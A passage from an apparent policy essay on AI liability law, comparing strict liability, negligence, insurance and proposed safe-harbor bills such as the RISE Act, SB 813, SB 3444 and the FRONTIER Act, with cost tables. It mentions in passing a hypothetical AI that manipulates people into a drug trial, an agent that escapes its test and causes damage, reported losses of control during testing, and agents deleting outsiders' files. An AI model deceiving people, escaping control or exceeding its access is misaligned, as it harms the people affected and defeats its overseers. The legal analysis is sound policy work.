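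A developer can't pay for a catastrophe that kills a million people, and nobody would be left to sue over human extinction. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses. His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone. A more capable system with the same fault might have waited for a chance to do something far worse. Weil would make the company responsible pay for that larger risk as well as for the injuries.

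The method works only if near misses are common. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of harm and a court could collect at most $10 billion from any company. A developer that pays $10 billion for each near miss would pay the full $10 trillion if there were 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, but only $100 billion, or 1% of the harm, if there were 10. Weil concedes that when near misses are rare, even punitive damages are unlikely to make developers guard against the worst risks, and that the country might then need a regulator that approves models before release.

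Judges might not allow such awards. The Supreme Court usually limits punitive damages to less than ten times the compensation, and a $10 billion penalty on top of $1 million in compensation would be 10,000 times. In 2007 the Court also held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. One precedent does help Weil. In 1993 the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did.

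### The model bills and the CLAIM Act

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants strict liability for frontier developers, published two model bills for state legislatures. One of them, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models abnormally dangerous. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If several developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the whole sum from any of them. A developer that publishes its weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by other people's versions of the model.

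The Future of Life Institute's best argument, in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is that "victims can't prove what they can't see", because a few companies keep the design and testing records to themselves. Courts could reduce this problem by forcing developers to hand over their records, as they often do in ordinary litigation, but that takes years and a good deal of money.

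The gas attack's 400 deaths easily meet the bill's threshold. The institute clearly wants to cover such attacks, since it gives the example of a model that helps develop a bioweapon. But the bill applies to harm "caused by" a model and doesn't specify whether a criminal's act breaks the chain of causation, so the developer could still cite the fertilizer cases. The escaped agent did only $200 million in property damage, so the incident would count as a catastrophe only if stopping the trucks significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

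The threshold could also cover harm that few people would call a disaster. Under the bill, deaths over any twelve months count together, so a hundred suicides in a year would be enough if plaintiffs could trace them to one company's chatbots. OpenAI might find that more worrying than having to pay for a bioweapon attack.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* has no such threshold. It would make every frontier model a product and its developer the manufacturer, and courts would have to consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. Developers would have to keep their test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer couldn't produce them, the court could assume they would have hurt its case. That would reduce developers' incentive to avoid creating embarrassing records, an incentive Ramakrishnan regards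 as one of the perverse effects of tort law. He doesn't think changes to liability rules can solve the problem, and wants officials or neutral experts to check developers' risk work in advance.

This second bill is hard to reconcile with a safe harbor, because under the bill, complying with a regulation or a voluntary standard doesn't by itself defeat liability. A state that passed it would give developers much more reason to want a safe harbor, but would also have rejected the usual condition for granting one, which is compliance.

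In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents harm them. Third parties such as the 300 businesses have the best claim to strict liability, because they never agreed to deal with the agent, got nothing from it and could do little to control it. Developers can answer that users also shape what agents do, so a company that gives an agent a reckless instruction should share the liability. That is a good objection when a customer runs the agent, but it doesn't apply when the developer was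 running it.

The CLAIM Act is only a discussion draft, but its aim has some Republican support. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Unlike Trahan's draft, it would make a developer liable only if it had failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills. Stan (2026) reports, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a separate draft by Senate negotiators would create a federal duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. If Congress passed that draft, developers could no longer argue that they owe no duty, but plaintiffs would still have to prove the other steps.

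Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House over new AI rules, but the White House does support liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, prefer existing liability law to new regulation. Because the administration relies on lawsuits to keep AI safe, it will find it awkward to offer developers protection from them.

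### Who would insure a catastrophe?

A company that fears a large but unlikely loss normally buys insurance, but frontier developers can't buy nearly enough. News reports in October 2025 said that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. OpenAI may have bought more since. If the $300 million figure is right, insurance would pay an eighth of the $2.4 billion for the gas attack, and OpenAI would have to pay the other $2.1 billion itself. The same reports said that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money to pay legal claims.

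Insurers are wary partly because a fault in a widely used model is present everywhere the model is, so it can produce thousands of claims at once. When losses are separate, as with fires at different factories, insurers can use premiums from customers without losses to pay those with them. They can't count on that when one fault affects many customers together. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure by an AI agent that caused 10,000 losses together.

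Some insurers are excluding AI from their ordinary policies. In late 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, issued optional clauses, effective January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. These exclusions also affect frontier developers' customers and people harmed by their models. A trucking firm whose own insurer won't pay for damage by an AI agent has more reason to sue the developer. If the insurer does pay, it can usually sue the developer to get the money back, and will have better lawyers than the trucking firm.

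Anthropic similarly warned investors in the prospectus for its stock offering that the whole insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. This warning deserves more weight than most in a prospectus because it agrees with what insurers have said and done. Insurance also could not cover the penalties that Weil proposes, at least in California, where companies may not insure themselves against punitive damages.

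### Why a board might worry anyway

Estimates of this exposure are little better than guesses, because they require knowing how likely a disaster is, how a court would rule on each step, and how much a jury would award. The odds in the table could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The law also won't become clear soon. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most cases settle before then. The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting may produce an early ruling on liability for users' crimes, unless OpenAI settles them.

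Companies often pay large sums on claims that no court has ruled on. In October 2017 a gunman firing from a Las Vegas hotel killed 60 people at a concert. MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel, had a decent argument that nobody could have foreseen such a crime. It still agreed to pay up to $800 million, without admitting liability, and its insurers covered $751 million of that. A developer facing claims from the families of 400 victims would be under at least as much pressure to settle and, on the reported figures, would have less than half as much insurance.

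Directors could also be sued personally. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors who make no real effort to monitor a company's most serious risks. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders accused Boeing's directors of failing to oversee the safety of its aircraft. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Directors of a frontier developer would find it hard to claim they hadn't been warned about catastrophic risk, because their own company publishes reports on it.

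## How much would liability protection be worth to a developer?

Complete protection from lawsuits might be worth about $2.5 billion a year to a developer valued at $1 trillion. That figure is based on invented odds and could easily be ten times too high or too low. A safe harbor that legislators might pass would probably leave out reckless conduct, copyright and suits by states. With those exclusions, the same developer would save about $900 million a year. It would save only about $150 million a year if families kept suing at the rate they now sue OpenAI.

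### A formula

For each type of claim, a developer can estimate how likely it is to lose in a given year, how much it would then pay, and how much of that payment the protection would remove. It can add these up, then add what it would save on lawyers and what it would pay for certainty:

V = Σ (p × min(L, W) × s) + C + R

V is the yearly value of the protection, and Σ means the sum over all types of claim. For each type, p is the yearly probability of losing, L is the award, and s is the share of the payment that the protection covers. W is the company's net worth. The formula uses the smaller of L and W because a company can't pay more than it has.

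C, the saving on legal costs, depends on the form of protection. A developer that spends $200,000 defending each of 1,000 claims a year would save most of that $200 million under immunity, and less under an affirmative defense.

R is the premium a developer would pay for reduced uncertainty. Companies buy insurance even though it costs more than the average payout, because it protects them from large, unexpected losses. A shareholder who owns stock in hundreds of companies has little reason to pay extra to reduce one company's risk. Founders with most of their wealth in a single developer have much more reason to, as does a board that is about to sell shares to the public.

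### An illustrative example

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, has $50 billion in yearly revenue, and gets protection that covers all its liability. Each year it would otherwise pay 1,000 injury claims averaging $1 million each. It also faces a 1% chance of a $50 billion judgment and a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm, in which case the victims win in court.

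| Claim | Expected harm or award per year | Expected cost to the developer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 injury claims at $1 million each | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% chance of a $50 billion judgment | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Total | $11.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The $2.5 billion is 5% of the developer's revenue. Adding $200 million for lawyers and a premium equal to half the expected cost of the two rare events would bring the total to $3.45 billion.

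None of these inputs is a forecast. The 1,000 claims are nearly 18 times the roughly 57 new suits that OpenAI now faces each year. No AI developer has paid close to $50 billion, though BP has paid more than $60 billion over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. No one knows the odds of a $10 trillion disaster.

### The judgment-proof problem

In the table, the disaster does $10 billion of expected harm a year but costs the developer only $1 billion, because victims can recover no more than the company's $1 trillion. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay a court judgment in full. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 for an accident will treat it exactly like an accident that costs $30,000 when deciding how careful to be. By the same reasoning, an electric company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear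 plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

There are two separate effects. The first is that companies take on too many risky activities. If a new model would earn the developer $4 billion a year and create the 0.1% risk of disaster, the developer would release it, because its own expected loss is only $1 billion. The public would bear another $9 billion. (The release might still be worthwhile if the model brought enough benefit to people who don't pay for it.)

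The second effect is that companies take too little care. Let p(x) be the chance of an accident when a company spends x on precautions. Society is best off when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. A company that must pay for any harm it causes, has no insurance, and has no particular dislike of risk will instead minimize x + p(x)W. When W is a tenth of L, it will spend much too little on precautions.

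Suppose a testing program would cost $800 million a year and halve the chance of the disaster, preventing $5 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would save only $500 million, so it would turn the program down. Under negligence, if courts regarded the program as reasonable care, a developer that adopted it would owe nothing even if the disaster happened. It would save the full $1 billion, so it would adopt the program. This is why Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence.

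*On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) reaches the opposite ranking when precautions cost money, as they usually do. If a company goes bankrupt, its creditors would have taken that money anyway, so under strict liability, precautions cost the owners slightly less than their full price. With a 0.1% chance of bankruptcy, the discount on the $800 million program is less than $1 million, too little to change the developer's decision.

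Shavell's model also explains why a developer might refuse insurance against a disaster even if somebody offered it. Full coverage would cost at least $10 billion a year, and nine-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that the developer would never have had to pay for without insurance. Immunity doesn't have this drawback, because the government that grants it doesn't have to compensate anybody.

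Governments could require developers to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that such rules can keep out smaller companies that ought to be allowed to operate. Compulsory insurance can also make companies less careful if the insurer can't observe how careful they are. Neither requirement would work for a $10 trillion disaster, because no developer has that much money and no insurer could provide it.

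A third remedy is to make other parties pay, such as a company's owners. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Under ordinary company law, those investors could lose the value of their shares in a disaster but would owe nothing more. Shavell also lists direct regulation, which doesn't depend on whether the company could pay, but is limited by how well officials can devise the rules. Officials should devise better rules if they can test models and read internal records, which is probably the best economic argument for giving developers some liability protection in exchange for that access.

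### Changing the inputs

This table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | Total if ten times smaller | Total if ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of injury claims | 1,000 | $1.6 billion | $11.5 billion |
| Average payment per claim | $1 million | $1.6 billion | $11.5 billion |
| Chance of the large judgment | 1% | $2.05 billion | $7 billion |
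| Size of the large judgment | $50 billion | $2.05 billion | $7 billion |
| Chance of the disaster | 0.1% | $1.6 billion | $11.5 billion |
| Harm from the disaster | $10 trillion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Developer's net worth | $1 trillion | $1.6 billion | $11.5 billion |

If the number of claims and both probabilities were all ten times larger, the total would be $25 billion, or half the developer's revenue. If they were all ten times smaller, it would be $250 million.

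The developer would pay the same amount for protection whether the disaster were more or less harmful. A disaster ten times as bad would add $90 billion a year to the expected harm without raising that amount, so a government would not attract developers by pointing to the scale of the possible catastrophe. Developers that care about the harm for its own sake will try to prevent it, but they don't need a safe harbor to do that.

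The disaster line is probably too high, because customers would also leave after a disaster and governments might shut the company down. If that destroyed 80% of the company's value before any court ruled, immunity could save only the remaining $200 billion and would be worth $200 million a year instead of $1 billion.

### What the exclusions remove

The example so far assumes complete protection. Suppose instead that the safe harbor doesn't cover reckless conduct, and that recklessness causes a fifth of the injury payments and half of both the large judgments and the disasters. The share is higher for the rare events because juries give their largest awards when they are angry. Suppose also that copyright accounts for 40% of the risk of a large judgment, and state enforcement for another 20%.

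| Protection | Injury claims | Large judgment | Disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $1 billion | $500 million | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Without reckless conduct | $800 million | $250 million | $500 million | $1.55 billion |
| Also without copyright | $800 million | $150 million | $500 million | $1.45 billion |
| Also without state enforcement | $800 million | $100 million | $0 | $900 million |

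The disaster column falls to zero because partial protection is worth nothing if the remaining claims would still bankrupt the company. Suppose a shield barred 80% of the claims from the $10 trillion disaster. The remaining $2 trillion would still be twice what the developer is worth, so its shareholders would lose everything anyway. The shield would save them money only if it barred more than 90% of the claims. States' claims for emergency services, cleanup and penalties, which the shield would leave in place, could plausibly reach $1 trillion. If they came to only $500 billion, the shield would save half the company, and the column would show $250 million.

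The remaining amount is $900 million, or 1.8% of revenue, and nearly all of it comes from the assumption of 1,000 injury claims a year. With 57 claims, the total would be about $146 million, or 0.3% of revenue. The safe harbor would still save the developer some legal fees, but it would do much less to reduce uncertainty because it excludes the claims most likely to ruin the company.

### The developers' finances

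OpenAI took in $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). It also lost $10.9 billion from operations (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). At that rate, complete protection worth $2.5 billion would pay for three weeks of losses each year.

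OpenAI could not survive as large a judgment as its valuation suggests. It had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese news report that relays figures from The Information. The company expected to use up $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, and had promised cloud providers about $665 billion through 2030. A $50 billion judgment is only 4% of OpenAI's valuation, but it would take most of its cash and securities. The company might then have to find new investors within months, which gives its board a decent reason to pay extra for certainty about its liability.

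OpenAI also owns little that a court could sell. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no debt and was spending just $46 million a quarter on equipment and buildings. Most of its value lies in its models, its staff and its expected profits, and victims would struggle to collect much from those after a disaster.

Anthropic is better placed to pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before its stock offering, and third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate, it would make about $7.4 billion of operating profit a year, and saving $2.5 billion would increase that by about a third. The offering then raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, though some of that went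 to existing shareholders who sold stock. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1.3 trillion by the end of the first day's trading.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is larger than either. In 2025 it had revenue of about $400 billion and a profit of roughly $130 billion, and it held nearly $130 billion in cash and securities. Its stock market value passed $4 trillion in January 2026. In the next table, each company has complete protection and faces the same claims and odds as in the example, so only net worth differs.

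| Company | Yearly revenue | Valuation | Value of complete protection | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 billion (recent annualized rate) | $1.25 trillion | $2.75 billion | 5.5% |
| Anthropic | $67 billion (third quarter times four) | $1.3 trillion | $2.8 billion | 4.2% |
| Alphabet | about $400 billion (2025) | about $4 trillion | $5.5 billion | 1.4% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have historically counted revenue differently, so the gap between them may not mean much. Alphabet has the most to lose in a disaster, so it would gain the most from liability protection in dollars, but it would gain the least as a share of revenue.

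Shareholders might also think of the protection as an asset. At a 10% discount rate, $2.5 billion a year forever is worth $25 billion today, or about 2% of OpenAI's valuation. At $900 million a year, the protection is worth $9 billion, or 0.7%. Both figures optimistically assume that no later Congress repeals the safe harbor.

Developers' own filings don't show how large their exposure is. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. But US accounting rules require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit only when the loss is probable and can be estimated. A 1% chance of a $50 billion judgment therefore wouldn't appear as a liability on a developer's balance sheet.

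### Which developers would gain most

Protection from injury suits is worth more to developers that sell to consumers than to those that sell to businesses. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people who are young, ill or suicidal. A business customer is more likely to lose money than to be hurt, and it usually signs a contract that limits what the developer owes.

Landymore describes Anthropic as the leader in selling to companies and OpenAI as more focused on consumers, though OpenAI's president says businesses now provide most of its revenue. Without chatbot injury claims, the $900 million in the example would fall to $100 million. That is about 0.15% of Anthropic's yearly revenue, hardly enough to influence a decision about letting inspectors in.

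AI agents could make liability protection more valuable to developers that sell mainly to companies. Anthropic has warned investors that agents acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable claims, and that its contracts may not fully protect it, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Those contracts wouldn't bind outsiders whose files an agent deletes. If such accidents became common, these developers would want protection from property damage claims about as much as OpenAI wants it from injury claims.

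Liability protection can be worth a larger share of a small company's value than of a large one's. Suppose a chatbot company worth $100 million pays ten injury claims a year at $1 million each and faces the same odds of a large judgment and a disaster as the developer in the example. The injury claims cost it $10 million a year. Because it can lose only $100 million, the large judgment costs it $1 million a year on average, and the disaster $100,000. Complete protection is worth $11.1 million a year, or 11% of the company's value, compared with 0.25% for the $1 trillion developer.

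A small company would therefore accept quite demanding conditions for relief from ordinary injury suits, but almost no conditions for relief from disaster claims. As with Character.AI, though, officials would usually gain little from inspecting such a company. If a small company built a model capable of a $10 trillion disaster, the threat of lawsuits would give it almost no reason to be careful.

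### How strict liability would raise the value

A careful developer isn't liable under negligence, so a safe harbor gives it little more than assurance that the courts will agree it was careful. A safe harbor would be worth more under strict liability, because a developer can then be liable even if it was careful.

The example assumed that victims of the disaster always win. With the last section's invented odds, victims of an escaped agent would have a 54% chance of winning under negligence and 77% under strict liability, so the disaster line would be $540 million or $770 million. Victims of a criminal's attack would have a 12% chance under negligence and 24% under strict liability, so the line would be $120 million or $240 million.

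The effect on ordinary claims could be larger. If strict liability let more plaintiffs win and so raised the average payment per injury claim from $1 million to $1.5 million, 1,000 claims a year would cost an extra $500 million. At the escaped agent's odds, and with the risk of a $50 billion judgment unchanged, complete protection would be worth about $2.8 billion instead of about $2 billion. Lawyers would probably also bring more cases.

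A legislature that wanted developers to accept oversight could therefore impose strict liability on all of them, then let those that cooperate go back to being liable only for negligence. Victims of a cooperating developer would keep the rights they have today, so they would lose less than under immunity. The main difficulty is passing the strict liability law, because developers would oppose it much more strongly than a voluntary safe harbor.

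### What the public gives up

Most of what a developer gains from immunity is money it would otherwise have paid to people it injured. If it stops paying $1 billion a year on 1,000 claims, those claimants and their lawyers receive $1 billion less. Its only other gains are certainty and savings on its own lawyers, which don't reduce compensation. A legislature can make immunity more attractive by covering more claims, but injured people then lose more compensation.

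Immunity also weakens the incentive to prevent injuries. Suppose a change to a chatbot would cost $100 million a year and prevent 200 of the 1,000 injuries. A developer that pays $1 million per injury would save $200 million, so it would make the change. With immunity it would save nothing, so it would make the change only if customers demanded it or the safe harbor's terms required it, and officials couldn't require a change they didn't know was possible.

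The loss of deterrence is smaller for disasters, because the threat of lawsuits covers only a tenth of the harm anyway. If immunity made the developer less careful and raised the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.12%, expected harm would rise by $2 billion a year. Inspectors would need to cut the chance by a sixth to offset that, which seems achievable if they have real access and know what to look for. But immunity that covered only disasters would be worth at most $1 billion a year to the developer, and nothing if states could still bankrupt it.

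A cap on damages would avoid some of these losses. If the developer never had to pay more than $20 billion for a single event, it would save $300 million a year on the large judgment and $980 million on the disaster, and the 1,000 people with ordinary injuries would still collect in full. The cap would also remove most of the uncertainty that worries the developer's board. But the threat of lawsuits would give a developer worth $1 trillion only one-fiftieth as much financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster, because it could lose at most $20 billion instead of its full value.

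## Which safe harbors have been proposed, and what would government get in return?

The main safe harbor proposals would give officials very little access to developers. The two bills that offer full immunity, Senator Lummis's RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444, mainly require developers to publish documents. California's SB 813 would require more access, but would give it to private certifiers. The federal FRONTIER Act of 2026 would require the most access, but it offers developers no protection from injury suits. Congress hasn't passed either federal bill, and neither state bill seems to have become law.

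### Immunity for tools that professionals use

The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would protect developers when a licensed professional uses their product to serve a client. (New York's similarly named RAISE Act is a safety law.) Suppose a doctor relies on a chatbot's wrong dosage and a patient is hurt. The patient could still sue the doctor but usually not the developer. The woman in the first section's example, who asked a chatbot about a painkiller herself, could sue as she can now.

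To qualify, a developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release. The model card describes the training data, tests, known limitations and safeguards. The specification includes the hidden instructions the model receives before a user types anything, any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance given to the people who rate the model's answers. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals how the product is known to fail.

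These are fairly demanding documents, but officials would learn nothing from them that the public wouldn't. No agency would check them in advance, and a judge would look at them only after somebody was hurt and sued. The bill also measures a model card against those of "industry peers", so if every developer published less, the standard would fall.

A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it discovers a serious new fault. Suppose it learns on March 1 that its model misreads kidney tests and publishes nothing. A patient hurt in April because her doctor didn't know about the fault could sue. If she had been hurt on March 15 instead, she could sue only if the developer had been reckless or had done something else the bill doesn't protect, such as fraud.

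The bill's findings argue that unclear liability keeps professionals from adopting useful tools, and that professionals have their own duty to understand the tools they use. The second point is reasonable when a doctor can recognize the error, such as an odd dosage, but weaker when no doctor could spot it. In that case, the immunity only moves the loss from the developer to the doctor's insurer or the patient.

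None of the suits against OpenAI described earlier concerns advice that a professional obtained for a client, so the RISE Act would not reduce the cost of those suits. It would do more for a developer that sells to hospitals and law firms. If such a developer faced 100 claims a year at $1 million each, and a fifth of the payments involved recklessness, the immunity would save it $80 million a year. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee in June 2025 and does not seem to have moved since. Its proposed effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed.

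### Private certifiers

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have left the certification of AI models to private organizations. The state's attorney general would license each certifier after reviewing its plan for dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer could choose a certifier and submit a model. Under an early version of the bill, certification would be an affirmative defense if someone later sued the developer over an injury or property damage. A later version made it only a presumption of reasonable care, which the plaintiff could rebut.

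That amendment greatly reduced what the bill was worth to developers. With the odds invented for the painkiller case, an affirmative defense removed 80% of the developer's expected payment and a presumption removed 30%. If OpenAI had to pay an average of $1 million on each of 57 new suits a year, the defense would save it about $46 million and the presumption about $17 million. (Both figures assume that California law governs every suit.)

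Dean Ball, the policy writer behind Hyperdimensional, proposed a similar scheme in 2025. Government-licensed private bodies would certify developers that volunteered, and certification would protect them from tort suits over their customers' misuse of the models. A developer that acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose the protection. The government could revoke the license of a certifier that ignored violations.

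Ball's scheme would cover the gas attack in the earlier example, because a customer misused the model, but not the agent that escaped from a test, because there was no customer. Lawyers would probably argue for years over whether a suicidal teenager who confided in ChatGPT had misused it, and so whether the scheme applied.

Both schemes require more than documents, since a certifier has to test the model or examine how the company works. But the certifier would learn most of the details, while the state would see the certifier's plans and reports and could threaten its license. Certifiers would also depend on fees from the developers they judge, so a developer could shop around for a lenient one. Licensing should limit this problem if officials know enough to recognize a lenient certifier.

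Ball has also suggested arrangements that would give officials less access. In Hyperdimensional, he says an ideal regulator would set technical standards that every developer could easily meet. Low standards would attract more developers, but officials would learn little from a test that everybody passes. Under his other compromise, companies or a standards body would write down the industry's best practices, and a developer that followed them would in effect be safe from lawsuits. A startup with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on its insurance. This version might give officials no access at all.

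SB 813 stalled in the California Senate in 2025.

### A shield for disasters

Illinois's SB 3444 would exempt developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train.

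According to the bill's official synopsis, a developer could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Such an agreement might include government testing, which would make SB 3444 the only one of these proposals to involve officials directly. But a developer can get the same immunity by publishing documents instead. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and model reports, so they could probably qualify with similar documents.

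The threshold could leave a developer expecting to pay less for a deadlier attack. Using the earlier figures of $6 million per death and a 12% chance that the victims win, a developer whose model helped a criminal kill 99 people and seriously injure nobody else would expect to pay about $71 million. If the criminal killed 400 people, the developer would expect to pay nothing unless it had been reckless.

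SB 3444 is worth little to a developer. The expected payment for the 400 deaths was $288 million, so if such an attack had a 1% chance of happening in Illinois each year, immunity would be worth at most $2.9 million a year. Immunity would be worth nothing in a $10 trillion disaster, because Illinois has less than 4% of the country's population and claims from people in other states would still bankrupt the company. A developer that supports the bill probably hopes that other states or Congress will copy it.

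OpenAI backed the bill (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Anthropic opposed it, according to news reports in April 2026, arguing that transparency rules should not come with a shield against liability. Illinois does not seem to have passed it. The FRONTIER Act's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists a different Illinois bill, SB 315, among the state safety statutes that the act would affect.

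| Proposal | Claims it covers | Main exclusions | What the developer must do | Who sees what | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Errors by AI that professionals use for clients | Recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud | Publish a model card and specification, and document known faults | Anyone can read the documents | In a Senate committee since June 2025 |
| SB 813 | Injury and property damage under California law | Purely financial losses | Get a certificate from a private body with a state license | Certifier examines the model; state oversees the certifier | Stalled in 2025 |
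| Ball's proposal | Tort suits over customers' misuse | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence | Get a certificate from a private body with a government license | Certifier examines the developer; government oversees the certifier | Never a bill in its own right |
| SB 3444 | Disasters with 100 dead or badly hurt, or $1 billion in damage | Intent, recklessness | Publish a protocol and a report, accept EU rules, or sign a federal agreement | Anyone can read the documents; officials test only if the developer agrees | Does not seem to have passed |

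None of the four would give officials a right to test a model, question staff or visit a developer's offices.

### Federal bills that pair oversight with preemption

The main bills in Congress in 2026 would make oversight compulsory and override some state law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a broad bill. Trahan said it would create real accountability for the most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*. The draft's preemption language drew opposition, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. On July 23, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's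 *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, a group that surely includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must also hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. The verifier can demand records, access to systems and interviews with staff, and reports to the Commerce Department at least every six months.

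The Commerce and Justice departments could ask for the verifier's full report and the material behind it. Commerce could also order an extra assessment whenever it thought one necessary, for instance after an accident. A developer that refused to give the verifier access would owe up to $1 million a day. If Commerce found that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, it could suspend the model's development or use, and a developer that ignored the order would owe up to $10 million a day.

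The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules are much stricter than California's. A developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it has happened, whether or not anyone is hurt. A California official said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, since nobody was hurt. OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. If each one counted and OpenAI reported each 30 days late, it could owe up to $2.4 billion under the FRONTIER Act, compared with $80 million if SB 53 covered the same incidents.

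In return for this access, developers would get no protection from private lawsuits. The sponsors' summary mentions no immunity, cap or special defense for them. The bill does give verifiers some immunity. If a model caused a catastrophe after a verifier had approved the developer's precautions, victims could sue the verifier only over death or serious injury, and only by showing willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. There is a decent reason for the immunity, since a small firm would be unlikely to take the job if one mistake could cost it billions. The immunity also gives verifiers less reason to be careful, though the government can revoke their licenses.

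The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents, in exchange for federal oversight. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it targets laws like SB 53 and preserves generally applicable laws and laws protecting minors. The families' negligence suits would therefore continue, as would the consumer protection suits by the attorneys general of California and Florida. States could probably still adopt the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill for catastrophes, because it makes developers pay for harm without requiring them to publish, audit or report anything.

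Developers might argue that the preemption clause bars some injury suits. In Cipollone v. Liggett Group (1992), a case about a smoker's death, the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state "requirements" about cigarette advertising also blocked some tort claims, because a damages award can force a company to change its conduct. A developer could argue that a verdict for failing to warn about a catastrophic risk creates a new duty of transparency. The exception for general laws makes this argument weak, but a company facing a billion-dollar claim would probably make it anyway.

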